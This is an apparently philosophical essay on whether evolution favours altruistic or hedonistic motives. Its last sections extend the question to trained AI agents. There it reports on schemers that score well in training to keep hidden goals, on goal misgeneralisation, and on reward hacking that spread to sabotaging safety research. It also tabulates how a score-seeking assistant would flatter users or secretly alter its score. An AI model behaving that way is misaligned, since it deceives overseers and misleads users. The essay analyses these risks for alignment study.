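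A reward signal in a mother's brain does not prove that she looks after her baby for the reward, because the signal is not a desire for reward. Suppose an altruistic mother wants only for her baby to recover, and then sees him smile for the first time in a week. We would expect her reward system to respond, because she got what she wanted. A hedonistic mother's would respond too, because the smile pleases her. If the response is equally likely under both hypotheses, seeing it on a scan should not change anyone's confidence in either.

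### Parents who have lost their pleasure

Many depressed people lose much of their ability to feel pleasure, so studying whether parents in this condition still look after their children would come closest to the test that animal experiments can't provide. Jamieson and Kohl list what goes wrong with parental behaviour in psychiatric disorders after childbirth among the important open questions.

Counting how often depressed parents help wouldn't be enough to answer the question. Depression also makes people tired and inattentive, so a mother might do less for her baby without wanting his welfare any less. If she did as much as before, a hedonist could reply that depressed people often feel guilty, so she may be helping to avoid feeling worse.

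A better study would follow parents for months and measure separately the pleasure they get from care, the relief or guilt they expect, and their energy. It would also compare what they do for their children with what they do for themselves. Suppose a father expects no pleasure or relief from anything and no guilt if he stays in bed. He no longer bothers to cook for himself, but he still gets up every night to warm a bottle for his daughter. Tiredness can't explain the difference if the two jobs take similar effort, and an ordinary hedonist in his position would have no reason to get up.

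He might be acting out of habit. We could test this by seeing whether he responds sensibly when she needs something new. Stich could still suppose that he has a hidden state representing that he will feel bad if he stays in bed. But that state could motivate him only if he still cared how he felt, and he has stopped feeding himself, which is some reason to doubt that he does.

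## Does the case extend beyond a parent's own children?

A parent who feeds her child usually raises her own reproductive success. Someone who feeds a brother, a friend or a stranger may lower hers, and selection might then work against helping, whatever the motive. So we first need to know when such helping can spread.

### When costly helping can spread

Sober and Wilson give a simple condition for the case to extend beyond a parent's own children. Suppose people meet in pairs, and some always help their partner while the rest never do. Helping reduces the helper's number of offspring by *c* on average and increases the partner's by *b*. In this calculation, "altruist" means anyone who helps and "selfish" means anyone who doesn't, whatever they want.

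Let *w* be the number of offspring that everybody would have if nobody helped. Let *p* be the chance that an altruist's partner is an altruist, and *q* the chance that a selfish person's partner is one. Their average fitnesses are:

- altruist: *w* − *c* + *pb*
- selfish person: *w* + *qb*

Suppose people interact in pairs, and an altruist gives its partner a benefit *b* but loses *c* by doing so. Let *p* be the chance that an altruist's partner is an altruist, and *q* the chance that a non-altruist's partner is one. Altruists do better on average if and only if *p* − *q* > *c*/*b*. If people meet at random, *p* equals *q* and altruists do worse however large the benefit. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, *p* has to exceed *q* by more than one third.

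When children take after their parents, an altruist's relatives are more likely to be altruists than a selfish person's relatives are. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, calculate the difference for full siblings, assuming that each child copies one parent, chosen at random. If one parent in 100 is an altruist, an altruist's sibling has a 50.5 per cent chance of being one too, while a selfish person's sibling has a 0.5 per cent chance. The difference is 50 percentage points however common altruists are, and whether children inherit the tendency through their genes or learn it from a parent.

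For first cousins the gap is only one eighth. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, helping would spread among full siblings but not among cousins, where the benefit would have to be more than eight times the cost. Since the gap between relatives equals their relatedness *r*, the condition becomes *rb* > *c*. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule, after William Hamilton, who developed the idea in 1964.

A gap can also arise among unrelated people if altruists tend to live together. For example, there might be two large villages of equal size, one with 80 per cent altruists and the other with 20 per cent, where people meet only their fellow villagers. Altruists would then meet an altruist 68 per cent of the time, and selfish people would meet one 32 per cent of the time. The gap is 0.36, just over a third, so altruists would gain 1.04 offspring on average and selfish people 0.96.

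Within each village, though, the selfish people have one more child than the altruists. Selfishness will take over both villages unless the villagers keep regrouping in a way that brings altruists together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists in the 1960s came to see this as the main weakness of explanations that rely on selection among groups. Dawkins later called this problem "subversion from within".

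All of this concerns behaviour. A woman who shares her food with her sister may want her sister to eat, or she may want to stop feeling guilty about her own full plate, and the evolutionary calculation is the same for either motive.

Relatedness also doesn't explain why children should be a special case, since a full sister is as closely related to a woman as her daughter is. But *b* and *c* differ in size. A baby will die without care that its mother can usually give without too much harm to her own survival or later reproduction, whereas an adult sister can usually feed herself. A lasting desire to help a child would therefore be advantageous more often than a lasting desire to help a sister, so the reliability argument gets weaker as it is extended from children to the rest of the family. Concern for friends and strangers would probably have to evolve in another way.

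### From babies to strangers

Batson proposes that people evolved tender feelings towards their own children, and that these feelings extend to other people they see as needing care. He thinks this is possible because human parents think about what a child's situation is like for the child, as well as responding to fixed signals like crying, and they can think about a stranger's situation in the same way.

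Similarity is the obvious alternative to nurturance as a source of empathy for strangers. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson cites a study that he and three colleagues published on both possible sources. A student should feel most for another student if similarity is the source, but she might feel more for a toddler or even a puppy if it is nurturance. People do feel for injured puppies, which is hard to explain by similarity.

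In a related account, the psychologist Stephanie Preston proposes that human helping grew out of responses seen in other mammals, such as a mother rat carrying a stray pup back to the nest. People should then be readiest to help when someone is young or helpless, when the need is urgent, and when they know what to do. That seems to fit much ordinary behaviour. For example, someone may jump into a river to save a stranger's toddler but feel very little for a middle-aged man with chronic debts.

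Selection might allow parental feeling to extend to other people's children because restricting it could harm a parent's reproductive success more than leaving it broad. Suppose a woman hears 100 calls for help from children, 95 of them from her own. If she responds to every call, she helps other people's children five times. If she responds only to children she recognises as hers, but fails to recognise her own 2 per cent of the time, she ignores about two calls from her own children. If ignoring one of those calls does ten times as much harm to her reproductive success as helping someone else's child, she loses 5 units by responding to every call and 19 (1.9 × 10) by being selective.

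That result depends on how often she meets other people's children. If those children made half of the calls, the undiscriminating response would lose 50 and the selective response would lose 10. The proposal therefore works best if our ancestors spent most of their time near their own children, or near relatives whose children were also worth helping.

Batson and Preston can explain how concern for babies extended to strangers, but people's motive for helping strangers would depend on why parents care for their children. If parents want their children to be well for the children's sake, people could come to want the same for strangers. If parents act to relieve the distress that a crying child causes them, people would also help strangers to make themselves feel better, and neither kind of help would be altruistic.

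The inference can also go from strangers to parents. If experiments one day showed convincingly that people have ultimate desires for the welfare of strangers, and if those desires came from parental care, this would be good evidence that parents have ultimate desires for their children's welfare.

### Wanting what the local rules require

All of Batson's participants were American, and nearly all were college students. Stich accepts for the sake of argument that the experiments demonstrate altruism in these people, but he doubts that they tell us about human beings in general. He relies on work by Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, who found in 2010 that people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies often give unusual results in psychological studies compared with everybody else. Altruism, like skill at throwing an American football, might be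 widespread in some cultures and rare or absent in others.

A desire that came straight from natural selection would probably not vary like that, so Stich has to explain how else people could acquire it. He begins with desires that outlive their original purpose, such as that of Tom, the runner who still wanted to run after giving up on the Olympics.

Another of his characters, Emma, obeyed the moral rules of her community as a child because she believed God would punish her if she didn't. She later stopped believing that God or anyone else would punish her, but she still wants to obey some of the rules. There should be many people like her, unless the mind keeps track of why it formed each desire and deletes the desire when the reason no longer applies.

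Stich asks why people would have minds that work this way, and borrows an answer from the philosopher Chandra Sripada. Many rules are useful because they let people coordinate. It may not matter whether villagers hunt at dawn or at dusk, as long as they all turn up at the same time. Selection could not have built in the right hour, because it differs from place to place. But it could have favoured a system that identifies the rules of one's own community and creates an ultimate desire to follow them. With such a system, Emma might not have needed her fear of God.

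If some of those rules require people to help, the system will produce ultimate desires to help. A child who grows up where everyone must feed travellers will come to want to feed them, while a child elsewhere may learn a rule about helping with the harvest, or no rule about helping at all. Selection would explain why people learn rules, but whether those rules require helping would depend on local history. Even if every culture had rules that require helping, biological evolution might be only part of the reason.

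Stich allows that an ultimate desire for one's own children's welfare may be innate, as Sober and Wilson think, while desires to help other people come from learning. This combination seems quite plausible, because it would explain why people everywhere look after their children but disagree so much about what they owe to strangers.

The proposal has no force as an argument against egoism, however, and Stich doesn't offer it as one. A hedonist can insist that Emma still expects to feel guilty if she breaks the rules. Stich sets this reply aside because he has already assumed that altruism exists, and so that hedonism is false.

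Another difficulty is that people like Emma may want to follow a rule rather than to help anyone. Suppose a host's community requires him to offer wine to every guest, and tonight's guest is a recovering alcoholic. The host will bring water if he wants his guest to be well, but pour the wine if he wants to do what the rule requires. The desire to follow the rule needn't be for anyone's good, so it would make egoism false without making the host an altruist. Sripada's system creates altruists only if people absorb the purpose of a helping rule along with the rule.

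Stich suggests finding out how common altruism is by studying the rules about helping in many cultures and running suitable versions of Batson's experiments there. These studies could also include situations like the host's, in which following the rule does the other person no good.

### Choosing partners for their motives

In 1987 the economist Robert Frank asked whether *homo economicus*, the self-interested agent of economic theory, would choose to have a conscience if he could pick his own preferences, and thought there was a good case that he would. Many of the most valuable things people do together, such as starting a business or sharing a winter's food, let each person be cheated by the others. A person who would never cheat can find partners for these projects, but someone who would cheat whenever it benefited him may have to work alone.

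The biologist Robert Trivers had made a similar argument in 1971. Rosas points to a passage where Trivers says that selection may favour distrust of people who help without feeling generosity or guilt, because people who help out of calculation may later cheat for the same reason. Trivers cited a 1968 experiment in which people rated those who helped for some later benefit as unattractive and treated them selfishly. They were more generous to those who seemed to help for the sake of helping.

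Rosas finds much the same idea in Darwin, who thought that people first learned to help because they expected help in return, which he called a "low motive". He believed that love of praise and dread of blame then led people to do more than this motive alone would have. If neighbours praise a person's character and not just her conduct, and give the best opportunities to those they praise, a sincerely kind person may leave more descendants than a calculating one.

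This argument has an advantage over the one about parents. Milk nourishes a baby whatever the mother's reasons for giving it, so selection can favour her motive only through what she does. But a prospective business partner cares about your reasons and will treat you differently if he can discover them, so two people who have behaved identically so far could have different numbers of children because of their motives.

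But it works only if people can tell sincere partners from fakes. Suppose two sincere partners gain 4 each from working together, a fake who cheats a sincere partner gains 6 while the partner loses 2, and anyone who works alone gains 1. If people spot and refuse a fraction *d* of the fakes, who then work alone, a rare fake averages 6(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 6 − 5*d*. This is more than the sincere partners' 4 unless people catch at least 40 per cent of the fakes.

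Spotting fakes may also take effort. Suppose a thorough check always exposes a fake but sets the checker back by 0.3. Refusing a fake saves a sincere person 3, so checking is worthwhile only if more than one person in ten is a fake. When fakes are rarer than that, people stop checking and fakes become common again. Frank expected honest people and cheats to coexist for roughly this reason. Trivers thought the same mixture would exist within each person, who would be inclined to be sincere at some times and to cheat subtly at others.

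Rosas considers the more radical worry that nobody is a psychological altruist and people only believe that some are. People would then prefer partners with a quality that no one has, and their preference could not make it more common. He replies that this worry can't defeat the argument while the existence of altruism remains an open question. That is fair, but it means the argument can't be used to show that altruism existed, only to explain how it could have spread once it did.

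Even if people are excellent judges of character, there is a further problem. Selection through partner choice can remove people who calculate their material advantage, but it is much less useful for separating altruists from people with a strong conscience. A good partner won't cheat when no one is looking. That is true of an altruist, but also of someone who would feel terrible guilt, which is one of the feelings that Frank and Trivers thought made people trustworthy. If she keeps her promises only to avoid that guilt, she is a hedonist. But her blushes are real, and her partner has little reason to care that her ultimate desire is for peace of mind.

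Rosas also mentions psychopaths, who feel no guilt and whose bodies don't react to signs of distress in others. Their condition lasts for life and doesn't seem to depend on how their parents treated them, which suggests to him that other people have an evolved mechanism for concern. He may be right, but psychopaths lack both the concern that would move an altruist and the discomfort that would move a hedonist, so we can't learn from them which of the two normally makes people help.

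### Preferences that other people can see

Economists have studied Frank's question with mathematical models. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, people choose according to their preferences, but the preferences that spread are those of the people who have the most offspring. A preference for something other than offspring can therefore spread.

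Suppose two neighbours dig a ditch that waters both their fields. If one puts in effort *x* and the other *y*, the first gets a payoff of *x*(1 + *y* − *x*). Each person's work is worth more when the other works harder, but too much work is exhausting. A selfish neighbour cares only about her own payoff, while an altruistic one also cares half as much about the other's. Each chooses the effort that best satisfies her own preferences, given what she expects the other to do.

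| Pair | Are preferences visible? | First person's payoff | Second person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish people | Either way | 1 | 1 |
| Altruist with selfish person | Yes | 1.12 | 1.44 |
| Two altruists | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Rare altruist with selfish person | No | 0.94 | 1.25 |

When preferences are visible, the selfish neighbour can see that the altruist will work hard, which gives him a reason to work harder too. The altruist gains more from his extra effort than she loses through her own. An altruist does better than a selfish person would with either kind of partner, so altruism spreads. Helmut Bester and Werner Güth showed in 1998 that altruism can be evolutionarily stable in interactions like this.

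Visible concern for others does badly in other interactions. If two people fish the same small lake and one visibly cares about the other, the one who cares takes fewer fish and the other responds by taking more. In general, as Alger and Weibull note, visible concern for others can help or harm the person who has it, and in some situations even visible spite is an advantage.

If preferences are hidden, the altruist loses her advantage in the ditch as well. Her neighbour assumes she is selfish like everyone else, so he works no harder than usual. Her extra work benefits him, and she ends up with 0.94. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in 2007 that when people meet at random and can't see one another's preferences, selection leads them to behave as if they cared only about their own payoffs.

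Real people are somewhere in between, since they read one another's motives imperfectly. They also choose whom to work with, which these models leave out. Later work, such as *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), includes that choice.

### When like meets like

Alger and Weibull kept preferences hidden but dropped the assumption that people meet at random. They allowed almost any preference to compete, including selfishness, altruism, a dislike of inequality and a fixed commitment to one course of action. The winner was a kind of person they call *homo moralis*, whose utility is

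(1 − *k*) × π(*x*, *y*) + *k* × π(*x*, *x*)

Here π(*x*, *y*) is her payoff when she does *x* and her partner does *y*, and π(*x*, *x*) is the payoff she would get if her partner also did *x*. If *k* is 0, she cares only about what she will actually get. If *k* is 1, she does whatever would be best if everyone did it, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's demand that people act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. If *k* is between 0 and 1, she gives some weight to both payoffs.

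Their main result is that the stable value of *k* equals the degree of assortment, meaning how much more likely people are to meet their own kind than they would be by chance. This is the difference *p* − *q* from Sober and Wilson's condition, measured when the newcomers are very rare.

To see why, suppose a few newcomers have a different preference. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability *k* and a resident with probability 1 − *k*. If newcomers do *x* and residents do *y*, the newcomers' average payoff is (1 − *k*) × π(*x*, *y*) + *k* × π(*x*, *x*), which is also the utility of *homo moralis*. Residents who are *homo moralis* already do whatever maximizes this quantity, so newcomers who act differently will get a lower payoff.

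Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by *c* and raises her partner's by *b*. *Homo moralis* counts the loss of *c* in full and gives a weight of *k* to the *b* she would receive if her partner also helped. She therefore helps when *kb* > *c*, which between relatives is again Hamilton's rule.

In another example from Alger and Weibull, two people get 5 each if both cooperate and 3 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets 2 and the other gets 7. People with a *k* of one quarter or less never cooperate, and people with a *k* of two thirds or more always do. Full siblings, with a *k* of one half, would cooperate two thirds of the time, and cousins never would.

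A person's *k* can vary between dealings, so she may be generous at home and bargain hard at the market. Her *k* for friends and colleagues can fall between the two. Suppose a teacher of business ethics influences 40 students in a class of 100, and half of all graduates go into business with a classmate. The degree of assortment is then about 0.2, which would make helping worthwhile if the benefit were more than five times the cost. But if people can see which group a stranger belongs to, and new values start within a single group, *k* should be zero towards outsiders.

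That prediction fits some human behaviour well, but not all of it. In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) point out that human morality also covers people we are not related to. They also note that human populations don't have unusual amounts of genetic assortment, although culture may create more, and that humans are better than other animals at working out what others want. If morality came from assortment and hidden preferences, humans would not be an obvious species to have it.

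Akdeniz and colleagues also found a counterexample to the theorem as Alger and Weibull stated it. It involves a task where the result depends mostly on whoever tries harder. If all the residents make the same effort, newcomers who randomly try a little more or a little less can do slightly better, with a payoff of about 3.751 against 3.75. The flaw is fairly minor, and restricting which newcomers the theorem covers would fix it. When people can randomise, though, the most stable preference often leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism, in which a person adds some fraction of her partner's payoff to her own.

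### What a utility function leaves out

Here too, a utility function only describes what a person would choose, so selection could favour people who behave like ordinary altruists without favouring psychological altruism. *Homo moralis* needn't imagine everyone copying her, and an "altruist" needn't think about her neighbour's harvest. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026), which applies the theory to shopping, describes the utility function of *homo moralis* as "merely a way to operationally express her preferences".

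Alger and Weibull illustrate this with an example. Two people are equally likely to end up rich or poor, and the rich one may give some of her wealth to the other. Suppose the rich one has 8 units, the poor one has 2, and reproductive success rises with the logarithm of wealth. A *homo moralis* with a *k* of one half will give away about 1.3 units, and one with a *k* of 1 will give 3, leaving both people with 5. They say that the evolutionary reason for the gift is that it evens out fitness between good and bad luck, but that the giver may well be moved by a concern for fairness. She could equally be moved by love for a brother or by fear of his reproaches.

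The theorem doesn't establish which of these motives selection would favor. Alger and Weibull observe that if every possible preference can appear, none is stable against all the others, because there will always be newcomers who want something different but behave exactly like the residents. They exclude these newcomers, whom they call "behavioral alikes," from the main result. A hedonist whose guilt makes her give the same amounts as an altruist is a behavioral alike, so selection in the model favors neither over the other.

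Taking the utility function literally wouldn't help the case for altruism either, because every term in the utility of *homo moralis* is a payoff to herself. Alger and Weibull illustrate how this differs from altruism with a puzzle that Ariel Rubinstein suggested to them. In a certain country, two people who meet get nothing if they make the same choice. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 2 and the one who chose B gets 1. Everyone there always chooses A. A selfish visitor will choose B, which earns him 1 and his host 2. A visitor with a *k* of 1 will choose at random, because that would be best if everybody did it, and his host will get only 1 on average, so the hosts would rather meet the selfish visitor. An ordinary altruist would also choose B, partly for the host's sake.

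The failure of *homo economicus* also doesn't refute egoism. Alger and Weibull show that selection works against people who maximise their own payoffs, but these payoffs are offspring or the resources that produce them. A psychological hedonist wants pleasure, and she may give up much of these payoffs if generosity pleases her. Even if the payoffs are read literally as money, they leave out much of what motivates people. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that *homo moralis* would then care only about outcomes, and that caring only about outcomes can't explain several regularities experimenters have found in people's choices.

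A wider range of choices could reveal more about a person's motives. Suppose a rich sister who usually gives her poor brother a third of what she has is offered a pill that would permanently remove any guilt about him. If she takes it so that she can keep her money, she probably gave to avoid guilt. If she refuses because she fears she would stop helping him, she seems to want him to be well. Our ancestors never faced this choice, so sisters who would have chosen differently could have left the same number of descendants.

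## What can selection arguments show about the motives of artificial agents?

With artificial agents, researchers can test some claims that Sober and Wilson and their critics could only argue about. They can choose what to select for, repeat the selection as often as they like, and then put the selected agents in situations that played no part in it. Nobody can rerun human evolution, or remove an ancestral mother's guilt to see whether she would still help her child.

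Most of the relevant experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high rewards. Normally a programmer chooses the reward function, which is the rule that determines how much reward each action receives. In some experiments, a search algorithm instead tries many reward functions and keeps those whose agents do best by some other measure. The search is then analogous to natural selection, and the other measure to reproductive success.

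### Letting selection choose the reward

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated a world of plants, predators and agents. Each agent inherited two simple neural networks. One controlled its movements and changed as the agent learned. The other rated how good the agent's situation was and stayed fixed for life. The agent learned to repeat whatever raised this rating. Populations that both learned and evolved survived better than populations that did only one.

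Ackley and Littman reported no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt their simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each design, stopping every trial at 2,000 steps. Populations that learned and evolved lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone and 837 for evolution alone. The original ranking held, but inheritance added only about 60 steps to learning, and populations that only evolved did slightly worse than agents that moved at random. When short lists of weighted rules replaced the neural networks, populations that only learned lasted 1,149 steps, so the kind of program doing the learning mattered at least as much as what it inherited.

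In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto asked which rewards selection should favour. Their agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness directly, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty.

Researchers tested 3,240 reward functions with values between −1 and 1. Every function that outperformed the best fitness-only function gave the agent less reward when it was thirsty than when it was not. The best penalty for thirst was only about 0.04. Some other functions kept the agent free of thirst for much more of the time, but it drank so often that it ate too little. Sober and Wilson's worry about "tricky engineering" applies here, although a fairly simple search solved the problem.

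A year later, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, found a much larger gap between rewarding fitness and rewarding something else. A simulated bird lived on a grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. The bird could see the worm only when they were on the same square, and whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. Fitness was the number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps.

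| What the bird found rewarding | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|
| Eating | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so that it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating and, much more strongly, doing what it had not done recently in the same place | 408.7 |

The bird planned its route as if its present observations contained all the relevant information about where food might be. When only eating was rewarded, it got stuck because it expected worms where it had found them before. The reward for novelty kept it searching.

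If a search over rewards includes the one based on fitness, the best reward it finds will do at least as well as that one. How much better it does depends on the agent's limitations. According to Singh and colleagues, an agent that learned well enough and lived long enough in a stable world could maximise its fitness by being rewarded only for fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels had similarly argued that people need intermediate desires because they misjudge the consequences of their actions.

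These results are consistent with Sober and Wilson's argument, even though the indirect goal did better. Their principle favours a direct device only if it detects its target at least as well as the indirect device detects the proxy. The bird can't detect a distant worm, but it can always tell where it has been lately. A parent similarly can't detect how many grandchildren she will eventually have, but she can usually see when her child is hungry. The bird's success therefore gives no reason to expect that a parent will aim at her own pleasure rather than at relieving her child's hunger.

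### Rewards that depend on other agents

Thirst and novelty concern only the agent itself. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used selection to shape how agents respond to what happens to others. They drew groups of five from a population of 50 to play two games in which agents earn reward by collecting apples. In one game, Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from a water supply, which earns no reward. In the other, Harvest, apples stop growing back wherever the players pick too many.

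Each agent received a reward for its own apples and an internal reward from a small evolving network, which took account of all five players' recent rewards. Without internal rewards, groups ended up with a total reward of about zero in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest.

The results depended on how Wang and colleagues organised selection. When they matched agents at random and selected each agent's reward network by that agent's own apples, the internal rewards made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. When they grouped agents with others who had recently been about as cooperative, the groups did very well. Grouping alone had no effect, since the agents also needed internal rewards that could respond to one another. In a third design, all five players shared one reward network, which was selected by the group's total apples. These groups were matched at random but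 did as well as those grouped by cooperativeness.

Costly helping between pairs requires helpers to meet other helpers more often than non-helpers do, and the first two results agree with this condition. In the third, the experimenters scored agents by their group's success.

The network that evolved in Cleanup seems mostly to have rewarded agents when other agents were rewarded, which is the closest these experiments come to selecting concern for others. The network that evolved in Harvest was more complicated, perhaps because players there also need to stop one another from taking too much. Wang and colleagues gave every agent perfect knowledge of the others' rewards, so the agents never had to work out whether another was doing well, as a parent must with a child.

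In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) let selection act through births and deaths in a simulated world of up to 450 prey and 50 predators. Each animal inherited how rewarding it found eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators, but had to learn its behaviour from scratch. In most of the five main runs of 10.24 million steps each, the prey evolved to find the sight of other prey rewarding.

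Kanagawa and Doya call this a social reward, but it isn't concern for others. An animal can like company because a group is safer, without wanting the others to be safe, just as a mother rat can want contact with her pups without wanting them to be well.

In one run, the prey split after about 5 million steps into two lineages whose different rewards produced different behaviour. One lived in larger groups and mostly found even predators attractive, while the other tended to avoid company and turned away from predators more sharply. Selection was slow to favour either lineage. They coexisted for over 3 million steps before the solitary one became more numerous.

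### A reward function is not yet a desire

The reward function of Singh's first agent does not establish that the agent wanted water for its own sake, or that it wanted reward and treated water as a means. The agent kept a table of the reward predicted to follow each action in each situation, and it usually took the action with the highest number. It had no beliefs about its own feelings and did no practical reasoning that could make one desire depend on another.

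The bird is a slightly better candidate because it planned ahead, but it ranked possible futures by whether they included eating and novelty. It had no concept of the reward as a separate thing it might get in some other way.

An obvious way to test an agent's motives is to give it another way to get the reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, did something close to this with agents that had to find keys and open doors on a grid. Besides the reward for completing the task, the agents had four simulated needs, which they could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or operating a door or box. A search of 1,560 training runs, split between two methods, set the strength of each need, how much relief each event gave and how fast the need returned.

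The selected reward also helped agents learn a task that the search had not used, though only 4 of 20 mastered it. All 20 mastered it when given a hand-designed reward with events specific to that task.

Metoyer then trained new agents with an extra action that instantly set every need to zero. Their average success rate over the course of training was 0.136, compared with 0.829 for agents without the extra action. They even did worse than agents that had no simulated needs and learned from the task reward alone. The search had never included such a shortcut, so it couldn't have favoured rewards that resist one.

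Although the shortcut resembles the whisky that relieves a hedonistic mother's guilt, the result doesn't show that these agents wanted relief. They had the shortcut from the start of training, so each use could have strengthened the habit. A better test would train agents without the shortcut and then tell them what it does. An agent that wanted relief should take it at once, while an agent that wanted the door open should keep looking for the key. Metoyer's agents can learn about an action only by trying it, but a researcher could run this test on a language model by describing the shortcut to it.

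### What does training select in a language model?

A large language model first learns to predict text that people have written. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which people or other programs score its answers and the training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. If two motives would lead to the same answers throughout training, the scores can't favour one over the other, for the same reason that natural selection can't favour one of two motives that produce the same care using the same resources.

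In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four colleagues argued that training may produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, and that this learned goal may differ from the one the training rewards. One of their examples was human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who want many other things. They also described a model that has a different goal but understands that it is in training. It might score well to keep the training from changing its goal. Like Stich's hedonistic parent, such a model would help people only as a means to its own goal, although that goal need not be pleasure or even its own good.

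Alex Turner argued in 2022 that we shouldn't expect a trained agent to want reward. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment mostly concern rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens the ones that led from seeing the rubbish to picking it up. It needn't give the robot any desire for reward. This is close to Garson's reinforcement hedonism, on which pleasure affects which desires last but is not the object of those desires.

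Garson's parent may gradually stop caring about her child if care brings her no pleasure, which would make her care unreliable. A language model's internal numbers normally stay fixed once developers release it, so if training had given it a concern for its users, a month of thankless conversations would not weaken that concern.

Turner's argument shows that a trained agent need not want reward, but it doesn't rule out that the agent will. A model that has learned what training is may think about the grader's reaction while choosing an answer. If the answer scores well, training also strengthens that way of thinking.

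Experiments on goal misgeneralisation show how an agent can learn a goal that differs from the intended one. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often missed the coin and ran to the far right. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behaviour. Putting the coin elsewhere in some training levels made the mistake less common.

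A team at DeepMind reported a similar case in the same year. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it, even though it kept losing points. The agent behaved like a host who wants to follow his community's rule about wine more than he wants his guest to be well. In both experiments, researchers discovered which rule the agent had learned by separating two things that had always occurred together, but they didn't establish whether the agent had a desire or only a well-trained reflex.

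### Several motives with the same score

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris turned these points into a general principle in Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* (2025). They call anything inside an AI system that influences its behaviour, such as a motive, a cognitive pattern. Their principle is that we should expect systems to have the cognitive patterns that lead to behaviour that causes those same patterns to be selected. At least three kinds of motive could pass this test:

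- A fitness-seeker wants the thing that selection favours, such as a high score.
- A schemer wants something beyond its training, such as influence over the world later on, and scores well because this helps it to get there.
- A kludge is a mixture of narrower drives that produce high-scoring behaviour together, even if none of them would do so alone.

A model that wants its users to do well can also score highly, but only as long as graders reward what is good for users. If graders also reward flattery, the highest-scoring model might both care about its users and enjoy pleasing people. It would then be a kludge, something like Sober and Wilson's pluralist but with a less attractive second motive.

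If all these models behave alike in training, their scores give us no evidence about which one we have. The likelihood ratio is 1, so our confidence in each motive should depend on how likely training was to produce it in the first place. A simple motive might be easier for training to find than a complicated one. A contributor to the discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that more thought about these starting probabilities would be useful, and asks for more experiments.

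The same contributor thinks that a fitness-seeker would probably behave in deployment much as it did in training, while a schemer is close to the worst case. Both help only as a means to some other end, so knowing that a motive is instrumental tells us less about the danger than knowing what end it serves. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also stresses that motives that produce nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes later.

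That follow-up notes that it leaves out an important possibility, that a system may reflect on its own motives. Stich's runner, Tom, might have given up running if he had asked himself why he still did it. Similarly, a model that thought carefully about why it helps people might strengthen one of its motives and abandon another, and its training scores might not predict this.

In 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which the context of a rewarded act affected what models learned from it. Its researchers let models learn to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting the way a program checked their answers. The models then also behaved badly in unrelated situations, including by sabotaging safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated, but the bad behaviour spread much less. The rewarded act was the same in both cases, but it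 seems to have mattered whether the models learned to cheat against their developers' wishes or with their permission. Graders who looked only at the cheating would have missed this difference.

### Telling two helpers apart

Suppose one AI assistant wants its users to do well for their own sake, and another wants high scores. (People disagree about whether current models have desires, but the comparison doesn't depend on that.) As long as the most helpful answer always scores highest and both assistants can find it, they give the same advice. To tell them apart, someone has to test them in cases where the most helpful answer doesn't score highest.

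| Situation | Assistant that wants the user to do well | Assistant that wants a high score |
|---|---|---|
| The grader prefers flattery to an unwelcome truth | Tells the truth | Flatters the user |
| The assistant is sure that nobody will score this answer | Still helps | Has no reason to help |
| The assistant will get the top score whatever it does | Still helps | Has no reason to help |
| The assistant can secretly alter its own score | Has no reason to | Alters it |

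The second situation resembles Batson's experiments, in which people could easily walk away from someone in distress. The third relates to a practical proposal in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, which compares some unintended desires in AI systems to human hunger. Selection made people care a great deal about food, but hunger is now fairly cheap to satisfy. Similarly, an AI system's desire for a high score needn't be dangerous unless developers make escaping their control the best way to satisfy it.

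Giving the score-seeker what it wants might therefore make it safer. It would also take away its reason to help, unless the developers made the reward depend on helping or the assistant had another motive. An assistant that wanted its users to do well would keep helping.

None of these tests is conclusive. A schemer that suspected it was being tested could give the first assistant's response every time. An assistant might also keep helping out of something like habit when it isn't being scored, as Gęsiarz and Crockett suggested people sometimes do. To rule this out, researchers would have to present it with needs unlike any in its training and see whether it still worked out what would help.

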